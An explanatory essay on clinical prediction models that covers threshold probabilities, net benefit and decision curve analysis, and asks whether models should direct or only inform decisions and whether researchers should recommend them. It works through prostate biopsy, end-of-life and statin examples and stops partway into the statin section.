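# Whether clinical prediction models should decide or only inform, and who should recommend their use

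## How a predicted risk becomes a decision

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will suffer an event. Doctors use these models to estimate, for example, the chance that a man with a raised blood marker has prostate cancer, or that a surgical patient will be sick after the anaesthetic. Somebody still has to decide whether that probability calls for a biopsy, a drug or no action.

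One question is whether a predicted risk should itself determine what is done for a patient or only inform whoever decides. Another is whether the researchers who test a model should recommend for or against using it, or report how well it performs and leave the choice to clinicians, who may weigh benefits and harms differently.

The word "recommendation" has a different meaning in each debate. A recommendation for a model is a statement, by a researcher or in a guideline, that doctors should or should not use it in practice. A recommendation for a patient is advice to take or withhold a particular action for one person. Either can exist without the other. A researcher can urge every urologist to adopt a model that displays only a percentage, and a hospital can install software that advises on treatment even though no researcher has endorsed it.

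Both questions depend on the same part of decision theory, which starts by comparing the harm of missing a case with the harm of treating someone who did not need it.

### What a model produces

Many prediction models come from logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, reprint a compact example for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The calculation starts from a baseline of −2.28. It adds 1.27 if the patient is a woman, 0.65 for a history of motion sickness or of sickness after surgery, 0.72 for a non-smoker and 0.78 if the patient will receive opioids afterwards. The total, z, is the logarithm of the odds, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^−z). A patient with none of the four features has a risk of about 9%, a woman who does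 not smoke 43%, and a patient with all four 76%. (The review prints the baseline without its minus sign, which would put even the first patient at 91%.)

A predicted risk is the share of people with the same recorded features who have the event, so it describes a group, although people often call it a "personal" risk. It therefore changes with the features the modeller chose and with the population. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, construct a biological marker with the same distribution in two populations. A person with a marker value of 1 has a 1.6% risk in the population where 1% of people have the disease, and a 15.5% risk in the one where 10% do.

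Statisticians usually judge a model on two properties. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients with the event above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

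Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If 100 patients each receive a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. A model can rank patients well by risk and still give each of them a predicted risk twice as high as it should be.

Neither discrimination nor calibration settles whether a doctor should use a model. Nobody can say in general how high an AUC has to be, and a model can be better than another on one property but worse on the other. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) also had some miscalibration. Choosing between them requires knowing how their errors affect patients.

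### The threshold probability

Suppose that a doctor can treat or not treat, that no further test is available, and that the patient either has the disease or does not. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, meaning how much better off that patient is with treatment than without it. Let C be the cost of treating a patient who does not have it: the discomfort, complications and worry which that patient would otherwise have escaped. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Treatment is the better choice when

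p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Rearranged, this is p/(1 − p) > C/B, so the odds of disease must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. Solving for p gives

p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest predicted risk at which the decision-maker would intervene. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on finding a cancer early or on a painful clinic visit. If the benefit of finding a case is four times the harm of an unnecessary intervention, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If the benefit and harm are equal, it is 50%.

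The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this threshold model in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, assign a separate value, or utility, to each of the four combinations of treatment and disease. B is then the difference that treatment makes to a diseased patient and C the difference it makes to a healthy one, which gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + B/C). Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a diagnostic test with risks of its own, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between, where the test is worth its risks because the result could change the decision.

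We can also infer a person's values from their choices. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at any lower risk, is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*). A urologist may find it easier to say how many biopsies they would perform to find one cancer. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, take ten as a reasonable answer. Ten biopsies for one cancer means nine unnecessary ones, so C/B is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. A urologist willing to perform twenty has a threshold of 5%.

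The derivation assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability of disease, but Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that preventive treatment often breaks this assumption. A patient who has had one clot in a deep vein may take an anticoagulant for years to avoid another. If "disease" means the second clot, it is also the outcome the drug is meant to prevent, so the standard model counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the underlying condition as certain. The patient should then take the drug if the risk of a clot without it exceeds the drug's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. As an invented example, a drug that prevented 80% of clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 4% of patients would be worth taking above a risk of 5%. A patient who minded a bleed twice as much as a clot would need a risk above 10%. The threshold also changes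 when a better or safer drug arrives, even if the prediction model does not change.

An older complaint is that thresholds worked out in this way often look implausible beside what doctors actually do. Djulbegovic and colleagues give this as a reason why the model has seen little use at the bedside. People do not reliably maximise expected utility, which counts against the formula as a description of how doctors decide. It can still serve as a standard for what they ought to do, though that is harder to defend if experienced doctors keep rejecting its answers after thinking them over.

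### Net benefit

The threshold determines whether to treat one patient whose risk is known. Judging a model requires adding up the consequences of using it over many patients. Some of the patients treated will have the disease (true positives, TP) and others will not (false positives, FP).

Take N patients and treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold, pt. Each true positive brings B and each false positive costs C, so the total is TP × B − FP × C. Dividing by N gives the average per patient, and dividing by B expresses that average in units of one correctly treated case. The ratio C/B that remains equals the odds at the threshold, so B and C drop out:

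net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt/(1 − pt).

Each missed case lowers the count of true positives, so the formula accounts for missed cases without a separate term. The threshold determines both which patients get the intervention and how much weight each false positive carries.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace the quantity, before the division by B, to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He called it the "utility of the method" in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a two-page paper published in *Science* in 1884. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the modern form, decision curve analysis, in *Medical Decision Making* in 2006. They wanted a method that accounted for consequences, which accuracy measures do not, without the external data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis usually requires. According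 to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, full analyses had proved too unwieldy for routine statistical work.

A model has to compete with the two default strategies, which need no model at all. "Treat none" has no true positives and no false positives, so its net benefit is zero at every threshold. "Treat all" catches every case and also treats every healthy patient. If the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) is π, its net benefit is

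π − (1 − π) × pt/(1 − pt).

The net benefit of treating everyone falls as the threshold rises, and it reaches zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, π. A perfect model would have a net benefit of π at every threshold. Kerr and colleagues therefore suggest dividing net benefit by π, so that its maximum is 1. In one of their examples, with a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 6%, the model achieves 55% of the maximum and treating everyone achieves 43%.

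### A marker for prostate cancer in 100 men

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with 100 imaginary men who have raised levels of prostate specific antigen, a protein in the blood, and are candidates for biopsy. Twenty-five have high-grade cancer, the kind that needs treatment. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. If urologists biopsied only the marker-positive men, they would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss three high-grade cancers.

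Whether that is a good trade depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, an unnecessary biopsy counts one ninth as much as a cancer found. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/9 = 0.167, slightly higher than the marker's 0.22 − 0.50 × 1/9 = 0.164. At 20%, an unnecessary biopsy counts one quarter as much, and using the marker has the higher net benefit.

| Threshold | Weight of one unnecessary biopsy | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy no one |
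|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.095 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.164 is equivalent to doing 164 biopsies among 1,000 men and finding a high-grade cancer in every one. It may be easier to compare the strategies directly. At the 10% threshold, the 25 spared biopsies are worth 25/9, or about 2.8 cancers, slightly less than the three missed. At 20%, they are worth 6.25 cancers, more than the three missed.

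### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve repeats this calculation across a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the analyst counts as positive every patient whose predicted risk reaches it and computes the net benefit. The plot has threshold probability on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis, with one line for each model and one for each default strategy.

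The range of thresholds is a clinical judgement. For high-grade prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues use 5% to 20% and give a urologist's reasons. About 5% of men aged 70 have high-grade disease, but nobody biopsies nearly all of them, and the infection rate after biopsy is around 4%, so a threshold below 5% makes little sense. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. In 2008 Vickers and colleagues had suggested 10% to 40% for a model that predicted any cancer on biopsy. A higher range is reasonable for that outcome because low-grade tumours often need no treatment. The right range depends on the outcome and the intervention, so a new paper cannot simply copy it from an old one.

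Readers should choose the threshold without using the plot, then find it on the horizontal axis and see which line is highest there. The strategy that line represents is the best one for anyone with that threshold, however small the gap, unless the test itself is harmful or expensive. If a model needed a magnetic resonance scan, and doctors would accept at most 30 scans to find one cancer, the analyst would subtract 1/30, about 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold.

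Kerr and colleagues warn against two ways of choosing a risk threshold by comparing points along the curve. Some people pick the threshold where net benefit is highest. Since the curves usually slope downwards, this favours very low thresholds for no medical reason. Others pick the range where the model's lead over the defaults is widest, which tends to favour high thresholds. A data set of predicted risks and outcomes is enough to draw the curve, but it can't show which threshold is right because it doesn't include how much a biopsy hurts or how much an early diagnosis helps.

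The full curve helps when people disagree about the threshold; if everyone agrees, one point on it is enough. If one model's line is above all the others across the whole range of plausible thresholds, that model is the best choice whichever threshold people prefer. Vickers and colleagues give an example of such a model, with an AUC of 0.822, which is the best strategy at thresholds from 5% to 20% and does worse than biopsying everyone only at very low thresholds. The marker in their example, by contrast, is worth using only for doctors and patients with thresholds above about 11%.

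### Why the lines cross where they do

The crossing point for the marker is 10.7% because three of the 28 marker-negative men have high-grade cancer. Using the marker means not doing a biopsy on any of those 28 men. A doctor with a threshold of 10% thinks men at 10.7% risk should have a biopsy, so for that doctor, using the marker would leave out men who need one. A doctor with a threshold of 20% would accept leaving these men without a biopsy.

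*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that this holds for any model. At a given threshold, a model does better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among patients below the threshold, who go untreated, is lower than the threshold. It does better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than it. For the marker, this second rate is 22/72, or 30.6%, so the marker beats both defaults at thresholds between 10.7% and 30.6% and at no others.

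The algebra also gives the size of the advantage. If s is the share of patients whom the model selects for treatment, net benefit equals s/(1 − pt) multiplied by the difference between the event rate in that group and the threshold, pt. At a threshold of 20%, the marker selects 72% of the men, so its net benefit is 0.72/0.8 × (0.306 − 0.20), or 0.095, as in the table. This helps clinicians who find net benefit hard to interpret, because they can instead ask whether the untreated patients' actual risk is low enough to justify not treating them.

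Hoessly's conditions also explain why poor calibration is harmful. If a model overestimates risk, patients whose true risk is below the threshold are treated, which lowers the treated group's event rate. If that rate falls below the threshold, the model is worse than treating no one. This happens most readily at thresholds above the prevalence. If a model underestimates risk, high-risk patients go untreated, and the model can become worse than treating everyone, mostly at thresholds below the prevalence.

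Kerr and colleagues describe a model that predicts twice each patient's true risk, used with a treatment threshold of 6%. Patients with predicted risks between 6% and 12% receive the intervention although their true risks are between 3% and 6%, and on average it does them more harm than good. The Framingham model, a long-established American score for cardiovascular disease, had a similar problem in a British validation study that Vickers and colleagues cite, with a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut point. By Hoessly's condition, the event rate among people the model placed above that cut point was no higher than the cut point itself.

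All of these rates come from samples, and in the example a single biopsy result can change the ranking. If one of the three missed cancers had been benign, the rate among marker-negative men would have been 2/28, or 7.1%, and the marker would have ranked higher at the 10% threshold. Hoessly therefore advises analysts to show the uncertainty around a decision curve, for instance with bands from resampling the data.

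### Assistive and directive use

The discussion so far has assumed that patients above the threshold get the intervention and patients below it do not. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that doctors don't always follow the threshold, and give the example of an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. What a doctor does with a prediction depends partly on how it is presented.

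Reilly and Evans (2006) distinguished prediction rules from decision rules in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*. According to Cowley and colleagues, an assistive prediction rule gives the clinician a probability without recommending a course of action, while a directive decision rule explicitly suggests a test or treatment based on the score. A directive tool may or may not also display the probability (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*). *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* (Wallace, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gives the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis as an example of an assistive rule and the Centor score for sore throat as an example of a directive one.

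In assistive use, the clinician sees the predicted risk and decides what to do. In directive use, the tool ties the predicted risk to a stated action, either by giving advice that the clinician can overrule or by automatically triggering a response such as an alarm. The two uses differ in who sets the threshold for acting. A doctor who sees a risk of 14% compares it, perhaps without noticing, with their own threshold or one agreed with the patient. With a directive tool, someone who has not met the patient has already chosen the threshold.

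Net benefit fits directive use better than assistive use, because the formula describes a rule that everyone follows. For assistive use it is an approximation. It could be too high, because doctors may ignore a good prediction, or too low, because they may know something about the patient that the model does not include.

Doctors do not always follow a rule, even when it tells them what to do. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, which tells emergency doctors when an injured ankle needs an X-ray, led to fewer X-rays and lower costs, and in one survey 70% of Canadian and British emergency clinicians said they used it frequently. The Canadian CT Head Rule, a similar rule for head scans, failed to reduce imaging in a trial by investigators who had already succeeded with the ankle rule. According to Wallace and colleagues, the investigators suggested that doctors become more averse to risk as the suspected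 condition becomes more serious, and order the scan whatever the rule advises. In terms of the threshold model, those doctors may have had a lower threshold for scanning than the one built into the rule.

Reilly and Evans asked for stronger evidence for directive models, which recommend a decision, than for assistive models, which only provide a prediction. On their scale, as Cowley and colleagues reproduce it, clinicians may trust a model's predictions once researchers have validated it in varied settings. Before anyone uses it as a decision rule, an impact study should show that it improves care by comparing what happens to patients with and without it. The stricter standard for directive models makes sense because they take over part of the clinician's judgement. But the lighter standard for assistive models assumes that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions, an assumption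 Cowley and colleagues state explicitly. Validation studies cannot test this assumption, because they compare predictions with outcomes and don't record how doctors respond to the predictions.

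## Prostate biopsy, where researchers judge a model for all patients

A urologist who reads a study of a new prediction model usually wants to know whether to use it. The statisticians who developed decision curve analysis think researchers can answer this question, often with one answer for all the patients concerned. Their usual example is prostate biopsy.

Doctors generally advise a biopsy for men with a high level of prostate specific antigen (PSA), for instance 3 nanograms per millilitre or more. Only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, and some of the others learn of a low-grade tumour they would have been better off not knowing about. A model that identified the men at high risk could spare many of the rest a biopsy, but it would miss some cancers.

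### Setting the range before looking at the curve

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg write in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) that researchers can recommend a model for clinical use if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable threshold probabilities.

Researchers must first set the range of threshold probabilities, based on the relative harms of a missed case and an unnecessary intervention. They then calculate net benefit for the model and for every alternative, including biopsying everyone and biopsying no one.

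For high-grade prostate cancer, the range of risk thresholds was 5% to 20%, which a urologist justified by describing how doctors and patients differ. His own threshold is about 10%. Some of his colleagues might do a biopsy at 6% or 7%, while older patients and those who dislike medical procedures might wait until the risk reached 15%. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) stress that he only has to rule out thresholds that would make no sense, not find the correct one. They write that patients should take part in decisions about their own care but need not help set the range for a study, because the range already allows for their differences.

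A risk threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy. According to the guide, it might be plausible for suspected skin cancer, where a biopsy is much safer and less invasive. A model that did worse than biopsying everyone only at those very low thresholds would therefore be acceptable for prostate cancer but might not be for skin cancer.

The rule therefore still depends on a value judgement, because researchers must choose the two ends of the range. Agreeing on a range is easier than agreeing on a single threshold. But a model can also pass more easily when the range is narrow, and the result gives no guidance to a patient whose threshold lies outside that range.

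### A test and a model in 1,000 men

The guide applies the rule to an invented study of men with raised PSA, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. The study compares a test that is either positive or negative with a statistical model that combines several markers. The test is positive in 40% of the men with high-grade cancer (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of the men without it (its specificity). The model has an AUC of 0.79.

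Of 1,000 such men, 100 have high-grade cancer and 900 do not. The test is positive in 40 of the men with high-grade cancer and 90 of the men without it. If urologists biopsied only the men with a positive test, they would spare 810 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss 60 high-grade cancers.

At a threshold of 10%, a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary biopsies. The 60 missed cancers therefore cancel out 540 of the 810 spared biopsies, which leaves 270 per 1,000, or 27 per 100. At the same threshold, the model avoids about 40 per 100. These are net figures. Using the model is as good as sparing 40 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy without missing any high-grade cancer, although in practice the model would miss some and spare more than 40. (The guide also mentions a gap of 5 biopsies per 100 between the model and the test, but the test's sensitivity and specificity imply a gap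 of 12 or 13.)

The test has a net benefit of 0.03, and the model has one of about 0.044. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero, the same as biopsying no one, because the threshold equals the prevalence.

The test looks worse at a lower threshold. At 5%, each missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary biopsies, so the 60 missed cancers outweigh the 810 biopsies avoided, and urologists would do better to biopsy everyone. The test becomes the better choice only above a threshold of 6.9%, the share of test-negative men who have high-grade cancer (60 of 870), so a urologist who would biopsy at a risk of 6% should not rely on it.

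The model does worse than biopsying everyone only at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which are well outside the range. It also has a higher net benefit than the test throughout. Under the 2019 rule, researchers would recommend the model and not the test.

They might still hesitate if the model were a burden to use. Urologists would have to run it on two or three men to avoid one unnecessary biopsy, which is little trouble if the model needs only a blood sample. Compared with the test, the model would avoid one more biopsy for about every eight men. According to the guide, whether that is worth it depends on whether the model or the test requires an invasive, harmful or expensive procedure.

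### Why researchers do not need each patient's threshold

If a model is best at every reasonable threshold, individual preferences cannot change the recommendation, according to the guide, so researchers can recommend the model to everyone without asking what each patient wants. For example, a man with school-age children who wants above all to catch a lethal cancer early might have a threshold of 6%, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might have a threshold of 18%. Men like either of them do better on average if their doctors use the model.

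The two men may still make different choices. If the model gives each of them a risk of 12%, the first has a biopsy and the second does not. The researchers recommend using the model but leave open what to recommend to each patient, so their recommendation is compatible with assistive use.

The guide compares a decision curve with the results of a drug trial. Researchers use the p value to conclude that the drug works, and the reduction in absolute risk to judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Doctors then prescribe the drug to suitable patients without looking up the trial each time. Similarly, researchers use a decision curve to judge whether a model would do good in the clinic. If it would, doctors can use the model when they discuss options with a patient, without consulting the curve again.

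This account of who should do what is fair, because a urologist cannot redo the analysis for each patient and has less information than the researchers about how the model performs. But hospitals do not adopt every drug that succeeds in a trial, and they may likewise have good reasons to turn down a model with a good decision curve. They may already have a similar model, or their patients may differ from those in the study. The thresholds may also reflect the pain and risks of a biopsy but leave out its price and the patient's time off work.

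The comparison is weaker when a doctor is treating a patient. A doctor who prescribes the drug has done what the trial supports, but one who adopts the model still needs a threshold to turn a risk of 12% into a decision. According to the guide, nobody could base a decision on a predicted risk of 40% without knowing whether 40% was high or low. So researchers can judge the model without knowing each patient's threshold, but the doctor and patient need at least a rough one to use it.

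### When the best strategy depends on the threshold

Sometimes no strategy is best across the whole range. The guide says researchers would then typically conclude that the model's benefit is unproven, or that the model is useful only where they can assume a particular range of preferences. For a more formal decision analysis, researchers could ask a sample of patients about their preferences and average the results over the answers.

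The marker in the earlier example of 100 men is a case of this kind, since it beat biopsying everyone only at thresholds above 10.7%. Vickers and colleagues call it helpful for only "a subset of preferences" and say they would prefer a marker that is better than any alternative across a wide range of preferences. The main objection to giving one verdict for everybody is that a urologist's patients might all want a biopsy only at a risk of 15% or more. For that urologist, using the marker is the best strategy in the study, and calling it "unproven" seems strange.

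When Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006, they reported the range of thresholds in which a model was of value. For the marker, that range would be 10.7% to 30.6%, and each urologist could check whether their own threshold fell inside it. Under the 2019 rule, researchers make this comparison themselves. They decide that reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20%, see that the marker is not of value at all of them, and decline to give it an unqualified recommendation.

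The 2006 and 2019 forms use the same calculation. The 2006 form gives readers more information but requires them to know their own threshold, while the 2019 form gives them a decision that depends on the researchers having chosen a sensible range. A paper can give both, and a reader who disagrees with the researchers' range would need the 2006 form to correct the decision.

### Two calculators that did no better than biopsying everyone

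Nam, Kattan and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators*, tested two models that doctors could already use. One was the Sunnybrook calculator, from a hospital in Toronto. The other came from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT). The researchers applied both to 2,130 men who had a prostate biopsy at one of five centres. The biopsies found cancer in 867 men (40.7%), and 403 of these had aggressive disease, defined as a Gleason score of 7 or more. (Pathologists assign this score according to how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope.)

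The Sunnybrook calculator ranked the men by risk better than the PCPT calculator did. Its AUC was 0.67 against 0.61 for any cancer, and 0.72 against 0.67 for aggressive cancer. It also did better on the decision curves, at thresholds above 30% for any cancer and above 15% for aggressive cancer.

But neither calculator added clinical benefit at thresholds below 30%. A urologist using a threshold of 10% or 20% would have done at least as well by biopsying every man. Few men would insist on a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so under the 2019 rule neither calculator should guide that decision.

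Hoessly's condition helps to explain the result. At thresholds under 30%, the calculators must have either excluded almost nobody from biopsy or excluded men whose cancer rate was at or above the threshold. Underestimating risk can lead to the wrong men being excluded, and the PCPT calculator underestimated risk for men at lower risk. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* also reports that the PCPT model substantially underestimated risk at low thresholds, despite a reasonable AUC of 0.735 for high-grade cancer.

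Nam and colleagues concluded that the calculators needed better AUCs, particularly for high-grade cancer. Better calibration might also have helped, and it is often easier to achieve because researchers can sometimes adjust the predicted risks without looking for new markers.

How firm the "no" is depends on which outcome the calculators predict. In 2008, Vickers and colleagues suggested a threshold range of 10% to 40% for models that predict any cancer, including low-grade cancer. If the 30% figure refers to any cancer, it lies inside that range, and the calculators may have helped men with thresholds between 30% and 40%. A report in the 2006 form would have included this. Under the 2019 rule, the calculators still fail, because they brought no benefit over the lower two thirds of the range. They also fail for aggressive cancer, where a range of 5% to 20% is more suitable, because they beat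 biopsying everyone only at thresholds well above 10%.

The study also included only men whom doctors had already chosen for biopsy. This sample suits the question of which biopsies to skip, but it does not show whether a calculator could find high-risk men among those with a low PSA. The usual practice is to biopsy none of those men, so a useful model would have to do better than biopsying no one.

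A model can also pass the rule when its accuracy looks doubtful. *Predictive accuracy of the Liverpool Lung Project risk model* (Raji, Duffy and colleagues, 2012) tested a tool for choosing whom to screen for lung cancer with a CT scan. In the Harvard group, one of three studied, the model's AUC was 0.76, barely above the 0.74 for years of smoking alone, and about 30% more cancers occurred than it predicted. Yet at all reasonable thresholds it had a higher net benefit than either smoking duration or screening everyone, and the researchers concluded that it could help to select people for screening. The AUC and calibration results alone would not have been enough to predict that this model would pass and the Sunnybrook calculator would fail.

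### How researchers misread their own curves

Leaving the verdict to researchers works only if they interpret their results correctly. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors in the use*, examined how often they do. They listed six errors from an informal reading of the literature, then used Google Scholar to find papers that applied the method and checked 50 of them for those errors.

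In 54% of the papers, the researchers had not chosen an appropriate range of thresholds for the plot. Half had not smoothed their curves, so chance variation in the data could look like real differences. A model tends to look better than it is when researchers test it on the data they used to build it. Among the papers that corrected for this elsewhere, 61% did not make clear whether they had corrected the decision curve too. But 92% interpreted the curve correctly, 92% used the correct outcome, and 81% clearly stated the clinical decision the model was meant to inform.

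Capogrosso and Vickers take the 92% for interpretation as evidence that the method is clear and intuitive. The 54% matters more for the 2019 rule, because a recommendation under that rule depends on the range of thresholds. A researcher who describes a curve accurately still has no basis for a recommendation if the plot covers the wrong thresholds. The sample was also small for a method whose original paper had more than 1,000 citations by then, and one of the two reviewers had invented the method.

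Vickers returned to the subject in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023). Two of the seven errors lead researchers to recommend a model that failed.

The first mistake is to choose the threshold from the results, which Kerr and colleagues also warn against. Vickers shows a curve for a model that predicts the outcome of a cancer biopsy and has the highest net benefit at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors typically do a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where the model does more harm than biopsying everyone, so they should not use it. Some researchers would wrongly conclude from the curve that doctors should use the model with a threshold between 25% and 50%.

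Suppose a man has a threshold of 10% and a predicted risk of 18%. He should have a biopsy by his own values, but a doctor who had taken a threshold of 25% from the curve would advise against it. The curve shows that the model would help people who already have a threshold between 25% and 50%. It is not a reason for anyone else to adopt a threshold in that range.

The second error is to ignore the result and declare success. A researcher looking at the same curve might write that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities". This is true, but it omits that hardly any doctor or patient has a threshold in that range, and a busy urologist could easily take the statement as an endorsement.

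Fixing the range in advance guards against both errors, because a researcher who has committed to 5% to 20% cannot present success at 25% to 50% as a good result. This works only if the researcher keeps to the range, since someone who has already seen the curve can always find reasons to start at 25%. Vickers therefore asks researchers to specify the range beforehand and to leave off the plot any threshold that no reasonable person would hold, such as requiring an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

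### One model and two decisions

The first error on Vickers's list is failing to say which decision the model is for. A model that predicts complications after surgery could help doctors choose patients for "prehabilitation", a programme to prepare them for the operation, which makes sense at a moderate risk. It could also help doctors decide whom to advise against having the operation, which makes sense only at a high risk. Because the reasonable risk thresholds differ, the same model could be useful for one decision but not the other.

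Duarte, Black and colleagues (2015) reached a similarly mixed conclusion in *Validation of the Patient-Reported Outcome Mortality Prediction Tool (PROMPT)*. The tool predicts whether an elderly patient will die within six months. At thresholds from 5% to 25%, it had a higher net benefit than assuming that every patient would die in that time or that none would.

The researchers concluded that the tool could help doctors decide which patients to counsel about advance care planning, meaning the care they would want if they became too ill to choose. This conversation does little harm if the patient lives for years, so it is worth having even when the risk of death is fairly low. The researchers advised against using the tool to refer patients to a hospice, because doctors generally want a risk above 25% before they do that, and the tool had proved useful only below that level.

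It is therefore incomplete to say that researchers "recommend PROMPT" without naming the decision it would be used for. A recommendation covers one decision and its range of thresholds, so a hospital that uses the model for another decision needs a new judgement, even if the patients and predictions stay the same.

Vickers makes an exception for general prognostic models. People with cancer ask how long they have to live to help them decide whether to retire, start a new project or visit their children. No single range of thresholds could cover all these choices, so he asks researchers to state that the model is for general counselling and lets them show a much wider range. The 2019 rule seems harder to apply here, because a model would have to be best at nearly every threshold to pass, and one that fell short at 70% might still be a good guide for most of these decisions.

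### Cost curves

Computer scientists have developed an alternative to decision curves called cost curves, which show the expected loss from a model's mistakes instead of the benefit from its successes. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), compare decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve. If a different model came out best on each plot, a recommendation could depend on which plot the researcher chose.

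Both methods place the threshold on the horizontal axis. With π for the prevalence and pt for the threshold, as before, the loss on a Brier curve is

loss = 2 × [(1 − pt) × π × (1 − sensitivity) + pt × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

The first term counts missed cases and the second counts unnecessary interventions. Millard and colleagues show that the two measures are related by

net benefit = π − loss/(2 × (1 − pt)).

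At a given threshold, π and pt are the same for every model, so the model with the lowest loss has the highest net benefit. In the invented study, at a threshold of 10%, the test has a loss of 0.126 and biopsying everyone has a loss of 0.18. The formula converts these losses to net benefits of 0.03 and zero, the same as before.

Switching to cost curves would therefore not change which model researchers choose under the 2019 rule. The rule compares strategies at each threshold separately, and a model with the highest net benefit at every threshold in the range also has the lowest loss at every one.

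Millard and colleagues do take one useful idea from cost curves. They suggest adding a line to the decision curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach if its risks were perfectly calibrated. If this line is far above the model's actual net benefit, researchers should probably recalibrate the model and retest it before rejecting it. In simulated data, recalibration could have improved net benefit substantially at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

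Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when someone adds up or averages results across thresholds, for example to get a single score for a model that is best at only some thresholds. Decision curves keep the benefit of finding a case the same at every threshold and vary only the harm of an unnecessary intervention. Brier curves keep the sum of that benefit and harm constant, so one falls as the other rises.

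Neither assumption necessarily holds for prostate cancer. Millard and colleagues consider a screening programme that uses a lower threshold for younger men, who may have more years of life to gain from an early diagnosis, and a higher one for older men, who have more complications. Finding a cancer is worth more in the younger group, so a net benefit of 0.03 represents a larger health gain in that group than in the older one, and a simple average of the two would be misleading. The Brier assumption would hold only if each additional year of age reduced the benefit of a diagnosis by as much as it increased the harm of a biopsy. They note that even this may be too simple, because the cancers that screening finds tend to be more aggressive in older men. To give both groups a single score, researchers have to decide how much a diagnosis is worth in each.

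## Statins, where a guideline or a patient sets the threshold

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors offer them to healthy people whose predicted ten-year risk reaches a threshold, which somebody has to set. Although researchers can recommend a prostate cancer model without knowing any one man's threshold, a doctor needs a threshold to act on a predicted risk.

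There is a good case for letting the patient choose the threshold for a statin. The decision is rarely urgent, and people differ in how much they mind taking a tablet every day for decades.

### From a drug's effects to a threshold

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but has a 1% chance of causing a serious side effect, such as a stroke or bleeding in the gut. Let p be the patient's risk of a heart attack without the drug, and r the share of heart attacks that the drug prevents. Taking it lowers the patient's risk by p × r. Let h be the chance of the side effect, and w how bad the patient thinks it is compared with a heart attack. The drug is worth taking when

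p × r > h × w,

so the threshold is h × w/r. This is the rule that Djulbegovic and colleagues give for preventive drugs, with the harm split into its probability and its weight.

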